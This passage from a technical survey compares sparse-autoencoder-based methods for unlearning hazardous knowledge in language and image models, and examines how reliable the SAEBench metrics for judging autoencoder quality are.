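**SSPU** (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*) makes two changes to RMU. It ranks latents by squared activation, much as DSG does, and collects the decoder directions of the highest- and lowest-ranking latents on the forget set. RMU pushes the forget activations towards a random direction, which SSPU first projects onto the space spanned by the low-ranking latents' directions so that the activations move towards something unrelated to the topic. SSPU also adds a third loss term that penalises changes to the weights outside the space spanned by the high-ranking latents' directions.

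Wang and colleagues describe the unrelated space as perpendicular to every direction related to the topic. Their construction doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes each direction perpendicular to the others in the same space. With 1,024 latents and activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, some overlap is likely.

They tested the method on gemma-2-2b-it with WMDP-cyber, the part of WMDP on cybersecurity:

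| Method | WMDP-cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.1 | 50.9 | 46.4 | 0.8 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 52.4 | 41.6 | 0.8 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| Steering with one latent, −200 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school math word problems. Gradient ascent and NPO preserve most of the model's MMLU accuracy but destroy its ability to solve math word problems, which multiple-choice questions alone would not have shown.

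SSPU scores 3.2 points below RMU on the forget set, but at most about two of those points can count as extra forgetting. RMU had already removed 83% of the accuracy above chance, and a score below the 25% expected from guessing doesn't show further forgetting. Wang and colleagues present the 3.2-point difference as better forgetting. The evidence for SSPU is a little stronger on retained accuracy. It averages 48.7% on the three other tests, compared with 47.6% for RMU, and most of the gain is in mathematics.

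The steering row does not represent SAE-based unlearning well. The method adds a large negative multiple of a single latent's direction without a gate, which breaks the model.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) selects latents in several layers that activate more often and more strongly on the forget set than on the retain set. It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. The first term of the loss pushes the selected latents' activations on the forget set towards zero, and the second holds the whole activation vector in place on the retain set. A third term keeps the final layer's activations unchanged on 20 ordinary sentences about the subject, so that the model can still write fluently about it.

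RMU replaces the whole activation vector on hazardous text, while CRISP requires only that certain latents stay inactive, so CRISP should do less damage to related knowledge. However, CRISP's loss measures the topic only through the SAE's encoder, so training might reduce the latents' activations partly by moving the information to directions that don't affect those latents, instead of removing it.

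Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, a method that makes the model's predictions on the forbidden topic resemble its predictions on a harmless one. They tried 200 settings for each method. Unlike most of the other tests, theirs measured side effects on ordinary biology, using high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. On Gemma-2-2B, RMU lowered WMDP-bio accuracy slightly more than CRISP, to 27.8% compared with 29.7%. But RMU also lowered accuracy on ordinary biology from 55.3% to 48.8%, while CRISP lowered it only to 54.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP did better on both measures.

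CRISP also had the highest overall score of the three methods in every setting. This score is a harmonic mean of five quantities, only one of which measures forgetting, so a model that has unlearned nothing can still score well. Unmodified Gemma scores 54.4 on WMDP-bio, above RMU's 51.9 and not far below CRISP's 56.7, and it outscores all three methods on WMDP-cyber. Two of the five quantities measure the quality of the model's writing, which CRISP's third loss term protects and RMU's loss doesn't address. The accuracies on hazardous and ordinary biology are better evidence for CRISP than the overall score.

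In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) erase concepts by editing a model's weights directly, without fine-tuning. Their method, PISCES, edits the MLPs, the parts of each layer that seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in its weights, so an SAE trained on MLP outputs can also split up those vectors. To erase Harry Potter, they find latents whose decoder directions promote words such as "Hogwarts" and check the list by hand. They then find the stored vectors that strongly activate these latents, set the latents to negative values, decode, and write the results back into the model.

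PISCES was tested on 11 concepts, including golf, uranium and Harry Potter, with 50 open questions per concept and 100 settings per method. All scores are percentages of the unmodified model's. On Gemma-2-2B, PISCES cut accuracy on the concept to 14.3%, compared with 21.8% for RMU, and kept 84.1% of the accuracy on similar topics, compared with 77.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES and RMU were almost level, at 7.7% and 8.3% for the concept and 87.6% and 86.7% for similar topics. The 95% confidence intervals extend about three to five points either side, so only the Gemma results show much sign of an advantage over RMU on these measures.

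PISCES erased some concepts better than others, seemingly because of differences in their latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated how well each concept's latents matched it, and better matches went with lower accuracy on the concept after erasure (correlation −0.72). For example, PISCES worked well on golf, which had clear latents, and less well on uranium, which had none. Erasing concepts that needed more latents also reduced MMLU accuracy more, perhaps because each edit adds a small reconstruction error. Both correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 11 concepts.

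### A later rerun of CRISP and RMU

The language-model comparisons above all come from papers that propose SAE-based methods. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) also compares CRISP and RMU, but the method it introduces, EMBER, does not use an SAE. EMBER removes a concept from the vectors that represent individual tokens before the first layer, using matrix factorisation to find directions that related tokens share. To test whether EMBER improves existing methods, Suslik et al. ran CRISP and RMU on 18 concepts, chose settings for both in the same way, and asked each question in multiple-choice and open form.

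CRISP erased concepts more effectively than RMU on Gemma-2-2B, but less effectively on Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts was 32.9% after CRISP and 43.4% after RMU. On Llama, it was 36.9% after CRISP and 22.8% after RMU, and RMU also preserved slightly more knowledge of similar topics. Ashuach and colleagues had found CRISP clearly better on Llama, but they tested different topics and used up to 5,000 documents, while the rerun used 300 sentences per concept. A small forget set may hurt CRISP more than RMU because CRISP has to identify the right latents, but neither paper tests this.

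Adding EMBER brought RMU down to 29.9% on Gemma, almost equal to CRISP with EMBER (29.2%). At least on these concepts, an edit made without an SAE removed most of CRISP's lead. As a control, Suslik and colleagues added random noise of the same size to the same token vectors. This left accuracy on the erased concepts at 62.2% on Gemma, much higher than the 49.4% for EMBER alone.

### Removing styles and objects from an image generator

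SAE-based unlearning has one clear win outside language. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) applied it to Stable Diffusion, which produces an image by removing noise over many steps. They trained one SAE for artistic styles and another for objects, on activations from all the steps. To remove a concept, they found latents that were much more active on images of it than on other images, and multiplied those latents' activations by a negative number while the model generated an image. On average, about two latents per object were enough.

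The SAeUron paper uses the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, which covers 50 styles and 20 objects. A classifier checks whether the unwanted concept still appears and whether the model can still generate the others. SAeUron averaged 97.9% on these measures for styles, compared with 91.2% for the next best method, ESD. For objects, it came second with 83.7%, behind SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights and scored 94.3%.

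Cywiński and Deja took the scores for competing methods from the benchmark, so they could not have tuned those methods badly. But their SAEs had an advantage because the training images covered every style and object in the benchmark, and removal was less accurate for concepts missing from the training images. Two follow-ups go further by using concept labels during training. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains its SAEs with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a loss that separates the activation patterns of different concepts.

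### The results side by side

In the table below, lower forget scores and higher retained accuracy are better. The baseline is RMU for everything except images. Arrows point from the unmodified model's result to the altered model's. The two rows marked "rerun" come from Suslik and colleagues.

| Method | What changes | Test | Forget score (%) | Retained accuracy (%) | Baseline: forget / retained (%) |
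|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static clamping | activations | WMDP-bio, filtered | 100 → 59.2 | 100 → 99.0 | 50.0 / 99.5 |
| Refusal Clamp | activations | WMDP-bio | 58.6 → 27.2 | 57.1 → 53.5 | 31.5 / 58.3 |
| DSG | activations | WMDP-bio, filtered | 100 → 29.6 | 100 → 99.3 | 50.0 / 99.5 |
| SSPU | weights | WMDP-cyber | 37.6 → 23.9 | 56.8 → 55.6 | 27.1 / 56.0 |
| CRISP, Gemma | weights | WMDP-bio | 55.3 → 29.7 | 55.3 → 54.5 | 27.8 / 48.8 |
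| CRISP, Llama | weights | WMDP-bio | 68.3 → 30.9 | 76.8 → 74.1 | 34.5 / 67.8 |
| CRISP, Gemma, rerun | weights | 18 concepts | 73.3 → 32.9 | 89.2 → 70.9 | 43.4 / 72.4 |
| CRISP, Llama, rerun | weights | 18 concepts | 84.4 → 36.9 | 92.4 → 76.6 | 22.8 / 78.0 |
| PISCES, Gemma | weights | 11 concepts, open questions | 100 → 14.3 | 100 → 84.1 | 21.8 / 77.2 |
| PISCES, Llama | weights | 11 concepts, open questions | 100 → 7.7 | 100 → 87.6 | 8.3 / 86.7 |
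| SAeUron | activations | 50 styles | 3.2 | 98.7 | ESD: 1.4 / 81.0 |
| SAeUron | activations | 20 objects | 15.8 | 90.1 | SalUn: 13.1 / 96.4 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. Retained accuracy is measured on unrelated MMLU subjects for the first three rows, all of MMLU for SSPU, ordinary biology for CRISP's original test, and similar topics for the reruns and PISCES. For SAeUron, the forget score is the share of images in which the classifier still detects the unwanted concept, and retained accuracy is measured on other styles or objects.

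### Who tuned the baselines

Apart from the rerun, everyone who ran RMU in these language-model experiments was testing their own SAE-based method, and they tuned RMU to different degrees. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for RMU and Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100, as many as they tried for their own methods. Wang and colleagues ran RMU with a single setting, which they also used for SSPU. That is a reasonable way to measure what their two additions contribute, but RMU might have done better with a setting chosen for it.

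The RMU baseline for DSG may not have used the best available setting. Muhamed and colleagues report 50% accuracy for RMU on 522 filtered questions. If that model answered the other 751 questions at random, it would get about 261 + 188 = 449 right, or 35% of the full set. Khoriaty and colleagues used RMU to reduce accuracy on the full set to 31.5% with no loss on MMLU, but they tested the base version of the model, so their result doesn't prove that the baseline was weak. By the same arithmetic, DSG would score about 27% on the full set, which is still lower than RMU's 31.5%, but by less than the 20-point gap on the filtered questions suggests.

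### The latents or the gate

DSG combines a set of latents with a gate that controls when they are used, while RMU has no gate. A company could add one to RMU by running the original model by default and switching to the RMU model only when a text looks hazardous. This would remove nearly all of RMU's side effects on history and geography, and would let the company choose a much more aggressive setting without failing the 99% limit. Comparing DSG with plain RMU therefore doesn't show that latents are better than RMU at suppressing knowledge.

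Muhamed and colleagues tested the two parts of their method, DSG, separately. When they clamped DSG's latents without the gate, large clamps still removed the hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy. With the gate, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% with similar or better forgetting, so the gate seems to provide most of the protection for other knowledge. The new way of choosing latents also improved forgetting, lowering WMDP-bio accuracy by 8% on average at equal clamp strengths.

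The latents are also part of the gate, so this is still a success for SAEs, but mainly as detectors. It is unclear whether the directions matter once the gate has opened. Farrell and colleagues' random-direction control would test this well.

The choice of test subjects also makes the gate's task easy. For biology, Muhamed and colleagues measured side effects on the same four unrelated MMLU subjects as Farrell and colleagues. For cybersecurity, they replaced computer science with biology, which removed the subject closest to cybersecurity. The Harry Potter result best answers this objection, because there the gate had to separate two sets of texts about the same characters.

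### What a multiple-choice score measures

Multiple-choice accuracy can fall without any loss of knowledge. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it chose "A" on 62% of questions after RMU, compared with 25% before, so part of the drop may reflect a new bias toward "A". A model that can no longer process the question will also score near chance (25%). When Ashuach and colleagues gave the RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B the harmless opening of a sentence about viral replication, it produced disconnected fragments.

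The opposite error is also possible, because a model can recognise a fact that it no longer writes down. Suslik and colleagues found large differences between open and multiple-choice questions about erased concepts. After RMU, Gemma's accuracy on open questions fell from 52.3% to 7.3%, about 14% of the original. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 73.3% to 43.4%, which is 38% of the original after subtracting chance. CRISP leaves 4% of the original accuracy on open questions and 16% on multiple-choice questions, again after subtracting chance.

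Suppressed knowledge is often at least partly recoverable, whether or not the method uses an SAE, so a low score after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

Open-ended questions also reveal more damage to neighbouring topics than multiple-choice questions do. After CRISP, Gemma kept 71% of its above-chance accuracy on similar topics when choosing from four options, but only 51% when writing the answer. The question format affects comparisons between methods because some do well on only one kind of question. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main results because it suppresses what a model writes about a concept but does poorly on multiple-choice questions.

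## How SAEs rank on the benchmark, and whether the rankings can be trusted

SAEBench is mainly meant to help SAE designers find out whether a new kind of SAE is better than the last one, rather than whether SAEs beat RMU at removing knowledge from a model. It can do this only if its scores depend more on the SAE than on random variation between runs. In 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP.

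### Matryoshka SAEs lead despite mediocre reconstruction

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven architectures on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Six of the architectures are described at the start, and the seventh is P-annealing, a ReLU SAE with a modified loss. The SAEs had widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with six target L0 values between 20 and 640 at each width. Most of the conclusions rest on the widest SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

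Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200 did best on five of the eight metrics: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, sparse probing and feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues put their lead on SCR and absorption at 30–40%. On the traditional measure, reconstruction quality at a given L0, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven below an L0 of 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, in that order, and ahead of P-annealing and then ReLU.

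This is plausible because their nested design includes a small inner dictionary, which has too few latents to replace a single "starts with S" latent with separate ones for "short", "snake" and hundreds of other words.

The lead of Matryoshka SAEs often disappears above an L0 of 200. On Pythia-160M, the other model in the main experiments, they had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. They may be right, but the evidence for the main result still comes from one layer of one model.

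ReLU SAEs did worse than the other architectures on five metrics, which fits the 2024 experiments, but they did about as well on unlearning. The widest ReLU SAEs, with an L0 above 200, had the best results of any architecture when a probe could use only one latent.

### Wider SAEs

Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and auto-interp scores in every architecture. SCR scores fell in most of them, so the SAEs with better labels tended to be worse at removing a spurious cue. Absorption also got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, whose SCR scores generally rose. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, also got worse on SCR, absorption and TPP as the number of latents increased.

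Karvonen and colleagues attribute the falling SCR scores to feature splitting. If a wider SAE spreads gender information across more latents, ablating 20 of them removes less of it. Matryoshka SAEs would be less affected because their inner dictionaries keep the general latents.

They also considered whether SCR fell with width simply because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE. They compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents at several values of N, the number of latents ablated, from 5 to 500, and report that SCR still fell in the architectures without nested dictionaries. But each comparison used the same N for both widths, so none ablated an equal share of latents. The caption of the figure with these results also says that ReLU SAEs improved with width. That contradicts the main text, and nested dictionaries can't explain it because ReLU SAEs have none.

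Chanin's later measurements allow a proportional comparison for two Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12. The table gives their average SCR scores over five runs.

| Latents ablated (N) | SAE with 16,384 latents | SAE with 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

When 20 latents are ablated from each SAE, the narrower one is ahead by 0.10. When the same share of each is ablated, the wider SAE is ahead by about 0.05 with 5 latents ablated from the narrower one and 20 from the wider one. With 20 and 80 ablated, the two are about level, judging by the rows for 50 and 100.

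The wider SAE of this pair can remove the cue nearly as well, but it needs about four times as many latents. This is roughly what we would expect from feature splitting, and it makes more work for anyone who has to read the latents. But this is a single pair, and the two SAEs may differ in L0 as well as width.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

The charts in SAEBench include a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA to 200 million activation vectors and treated each component as a latent. PCA reconstructs every vector perfectly because it only rotates the coordinates, but it isn't sparse, since its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions in the vector.

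SAEs had much higher auto-interp scores than PCA components, the model's MLP neurons or the individual numbers in its activation vectors. In sparse probing, their advantage over PCA was larger with five latents than with one.

PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, since it uses no labels and isn't designed to be sparse. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. The clearest case is RAVEL, where their supervised method scored well above the SAEs. They kept these tasks to cover different aspects of SAE quality, which is reasonable in a benchmark for comparing SAEs with one another, but the best SAE on a task may still be a worse choice than another method.

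Sparse probing has a similar problem. Chanin cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that probes on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression, including when training data were scarce or badly labelled. That work also led to sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that was later added to SAEBench and uses 113 datasets instead of five. It was the most reliable score in the audit.

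### The same SAE with different random seeds

Karvonen and colleagues wanted deterministic metrics, so that repeating a test would give the same number. A fixed random seed achieves this, but it also hides how much the number would change with another seed. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65,536 latents, with a different seed each time, so any spread in the scores was noise.

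From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 95% level:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The formula includes √2 because both scores are noisy. It uses 2.78 instead of 1.96 because s is estimated from five runs and not known exactly. For rows marked with an asterisk, the last column applies this formula to Chanin's standard deviations.

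| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 20* | 0.263 | 0.008 | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10* | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.04 |
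| TPP, N = 20* | 0.045 | 0.016 | 36% | 0.06 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

Chanin calls N = 10 ablated latents the canonical setting for SCR and TPP, whereas SAEBench's main results use 20. TPP is unreliable on this SAE at both settings. At N = 20, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected with a single run of each SAE is larger than this SAE's score, so another SAE would have to score more than twice as high to be distinguished from it.

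SCR is much steadier. A 30% lead over a score of 0.263 is about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.03. If other SAEs have similar noise, seed choice can't explain Matryoshka SAEs' lead on SCR, though it could explain small differences between the other architectures.

TPP scores varied most on Gemma. At N = 50, the standard deviation was 23% and 18% of the mean for two Gemma Scope SAEs, but only about 7% for an SAE on GPT-2 small and 6% for one on Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging five runs of each SAE also helps, lowering the threshold to about 1.5 s by Chanin's formula (his paper gives 1.0 s, apparently because it omits a factor of √2). For TPP at N = 20, that threshold is still 0.02, or about half the score.

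RAVEL's final score, the mean of its cause and isolation scores, had a standard deviation of only 0.001, although each component had one of nearly 0.02. The two components must therefore move in opposite directions, presumably because the trained mask sometimes changes the target attribute more often but preserves the others less well, and sometimes does the reverse. The cause score reported alone would mostly reflect this trade-off.

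### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should improve as it trains, at least up to a point, and a measure of its quality should rise too. Chanin tested this with two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 32,768 latents. One SAE of each type had 50 active latents per token and the other had 100. He trained them on 1.5 billion tokens, saved 28 checkpoints of each, and fitted a straight line to the scores after the first 100 million tokens. The table gives the slopes in points per billion tokens.

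| Score and SAE | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK, L0 50 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, BatchTopK, L0 100 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, L0 50 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, L0 100 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |
| SCR, BatchTopK, L0 50 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR, BatchTopK, L0 100 | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.060 |

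For the Matryoshka SAEs, SCR fell only when N was 50 or more. The BatchTopK results are more worrying because they include the settings researchers normally use. A slope of −0.065 means that SCR fell by about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens of the fit, three times the smallest reliable difference for SCR at N = 20. TPP did better here than on the noise test, rising for all four SAEs at N = 10 and for three of them at N = 20.

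These results seem to contradict the 2024 paper, in which Karvonen and colleagues offered rising scores as evidence that SCR and TPP work. The experiments differed in nearly every respect:

| | 2024 paper | SAEBench | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | six TopK, six ReLU | TopK and ReLU | two BatchTopK, two Matryoshka |
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Latents ablated (N) | up to 50 | 20 in the main results | 2 to 500 |
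| Training tokens | 200 million | 500 million | 1.5 billion |
| Checkpoints, in millions of tokens | 0, 2, 20, 62, 200 | 0, 5, 15, 50, 150, 500 | 28, up to 1,500 |
| Reported trend | SCR and TPP rise on average | many metrics near their final level by 50 million, then slow improvement | depends on N and architecture |

The difference in token counts may be enough to reconcile the two results. Chanin's fitted lines begin after the first 100 million tokens, and only the last of the five checkpoints from 2024 comes after that point. SCR and TPP could rise steeply at first, as random directions turn into usable latents, and then decline slowly over the next billion tokens. Neither experiment rules this out. The layer, the architecture and the use of Claude to filter latents in 2024 could also matter, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

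Chanin goes further and says the decline implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His slopes don't establish this, because they leave out the untrained SAE and everything else before 100 million tokens. They do show that SCR would often give a higher score to an SAE with less training than to the same SAE with more.

Whether that is a fault in SCR depends on whether the longer-trained SAE is better. The training loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and absorption can improve both while making concepts harder to remove. An SAE could therefore get worse at isolating gender as its loss goes down, in which case the lower SCR score would be accurate. However, sparse probing, sae-probes, auto-interp and RAVEL's final score all rose throughout training for all four SAEs. RAVEL is the most relevant of these because it also tests whether an intervention on latents can change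 one attribute without changing others.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

The four SAEs in that experiment were chosen to be very different, and SCR separated them fairly well at small N. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with N up to 20, against 1.8 for auto-interp, 2.6 for RAVEL's final score, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 14.2 for reconstruction error. By this test, SCR is better than auto-interp for the broad comparisons between architectures that SAEBench reports.

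Most research involves finer distinctions, such as whether to change one setting of an existing architecture. To test a distinction of this kind, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many inner dictionary sizes each training step used. He trained each variant three times with different seeds, on 300 million tokens. He then split the variance in each score into differences between variants, differences between training runs of the same variant, and fluctuation between checkpoints.

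For SCR at N = 20, the variant accounted for 15% of the variance and the training seed for 68%. For TPP at N = 20, the variant accounted for 5% and fluctuation between checkpoints for 80%. Only seven of the 34 scores he examined passed his threshold of 20% of the variance due to the variant. They were four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's final score.

The large effect of the training seed on SCR is not very surprising. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which Chanin cites, found that only about 30% of latents recur when the same SAE is retrained with a new seed. SCR depends on a few dozen latents, so the score is sensitive to which ones a particular run finds.

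On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR at N = 10 and TPP at N = 10 and 20, each of the three seeds gave a different winner among the four variants. This is less damning than it sounds, because picking winners at random would give three different ones 38% of the time. The four variants may also be almost equally good, in which case a sound metric shouldn't separate them. Even so, a researcher who trains each variant once and picks the one with the best SCR score is probably picking a lucky seed.

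The metrics also barely agreed with one another on the four similar SAEs, where their average rank correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different ones. Karvonen and colleagues had advised comparing SAEs across a range of L0 values, partly to avoid mistaking noise for progress. Doing so seems necessary but, for variants this similar, not sufficient.

### Data with known concepts

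A score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Nobody knows the correct set of concepts in a language model's activations, so Chanin turned to artificial activations made from concepts he could specify. He used SynthSAEBench-16k, from a benchmark that he and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released in 2026. It has 16,384 planted concepts, each with a random direction d_i of length 1. An artificial activation vector is a sum of the concepts present:

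x = Σ c_i d_i + b

Here c_i is zero if concept i is absent and usually a random positive number if it is present. The term b is a constant offset. Some concepts are much more common than others, as with words in a language. To imitate hierarchies such as "animal, dog, poodle", 10,880 of the concepts form 128 trees. A concept in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together. The other 5,504 concepts are independent.

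Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these vectors, covering five architectures at seven levels of L0 from 15 to 45. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for only the most common quarter of the concepts. Training did not use the list of directions, but Chanin could compare the SAEs with it afterwards in two ways.

One measure, GT-MCC, compares the SAE's decoder directions with the planted ones. It pairs each latent with a different planted concept to make the overall match as close as possible, then averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. A score of 1 means that the directions match exactly.

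The other, GT-F1, concerns the encoder. It takes the planted concept that best correlates with each latent and checks whether the latent is active exactly when the concept is present. F1 combines precision P, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall R, the share of the concept's occurrences that it catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a latent activates on 80% of the occurrences and half of its activations are false positives, its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62.

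Chanin then built artificial versions of the benchmark tests. For SCR, he chose pairs of concepts from different trees and made one the target and the other the misleading cue. For TPP, he used groups of four concepts with the same parent in place of four professions. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the two measures of true quality across the 35 SAEs. +1 means the score ranks the SAEs perfectly, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse order.

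| Score | GT-MCC, N = 10 | GT-MCC, N = 100 | GT-MCC, N = 500 | GT-F1, N = 10 | GT-F1, N = 100 | GT-F1, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |

SCR is a decent guide at N = 10 but misleading at N = 500. The correlation was already −0.31 at N = 50. In a smaller test with 15 of the SAEs, it stayed positive up to N = 20, a range that includes the setting used for SAEBench's main results.

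The reversal at N = 500 is a good reason to distrust SCR with many latents, but large values of N remove a bigger share of this small SAE than of a real one. Ablating 500 of 4,096 latents removes 12% of the SAE, whereas ablating 500 of 65,536 removes less than 1%.

Chanin constructed a perfect SAE by hand, with the true directions of the 4,096 most common concepts in its decoder and an encoder that always gave the correct activations. At N = 10, it had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, all of which were worse by both measures of quality.

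The fixed number of ablated latents, N, may be the cause. In the artificial SCR test, the misleading cue is either one planted concept or a combination of two, so a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for it. The test ablates ten anyway, and some of the others may carry information about the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the biased probe is 75% accurate and the oracle 95%. Ablating the right latent of the perfect SAE raises the probe's accuracy to 95%, but ablating nine more lowers it to 91%, for a score of 0.80. A flawed SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents reaches 93% and scores 0.90. Chanin doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, letting N vary with the concept might fix much of SCR, but researchers would need a fair way to choose N.

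TPP may simply favour SAEs with many active latents (a high L0). At N = 500 it agrees with GT-MCC and disagrees with GT-F1, most likely because of L0. As L0 rises, GT-MCC tends to rise slightly or stay level, while GT-F1 falls in most architectures because the latents activate when they shouldn't. A bias towards high L0 would produce this pattern, and would also fit Karvonen and colleagues' finding that TPP on Gemma-2-2B was highest for SAEs with an L0 above 400.

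As a control for TPP, Chanin used groups of rarer concepts that the SAEs had too few latents to represent. Scores on these groups should be a poor measure of an SAE's quality, yet at N = 10 they correlated better with GT-MCC (+0.42) than the scores on common concepts did.

Sparse probing did much better. With 16 latents, its correlation with GT-MCC was +0.49 for single concepts and +0.87 for combinations of two or three. The single-concept correlation was lower partly because nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate on single concepts, so their scores barely differed.

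When Chanin changed the statistics of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR at N = 10 and GT-MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He takes this as further evidence that SCR is fragile, but it is weaker evidence than the perfect SAE's low score. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and with five items, rank correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of 0.5.

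### Random models and random latents

Another way to test a score is to compute it for SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing for them to find. Heap and colleagues raised the concern in 2025 that such SAEs can still look interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, both on the finished model and on the same model before any training.

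The SAEs from the finished model did much better than those from the random model on SCR and sparse probing, but only slightly better on auto-interp. On TPP, the SAEs from the random model scored higher.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that this doesn't discredit TPP, because TPP measures changes in accuracy within one model and they never intended it for comparing models. Probes on the random model also start at lower accuracy. In the sparse probing tasks, for instance, probes on the full activation vector reached 84% on the random model and 94% on the fully trained one.

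The first part of the reply is fair. As for the second, a weak probe could either lower or raise TPP scores. A probe that starts at 84% can lose only 34 points before it reaches chance, compared with 44 for one that starts at 94%, which should make high scores harder to get. But a weak probe may make many of its decisions by small margins, so that a slight change to the vector flips them. Without the margins, there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

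A random model's activations still depend on the words in the text, so an SAE can find a latent for "dental" even though the model has learned nothing about dentists. Ablating that latent would lower the dentist probe's accuracy but not that of the other probes. A random model can therefore get high TPP scores even when they are calculated correctly, but such scores suggest that TPP can reward an SAE for isolating single words.

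Chanin altered the SAE instead of the model, making two damaged copies of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. In one he shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had an unrelated decoder direction. In the other he replaced all the weights with random ones and set the threshold to keep L0 the same.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
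|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the sparse probing or auto-interp scores, since neither uses the decoder. SCR fell to zero, as it should, because ablating a latent now subtracts an unrelated direction. This is the best result for SCR in the audit. TPP also fell almost to zero, but its original score was so low and noisy (a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs) that the drop is only about one and a half standard deviations.

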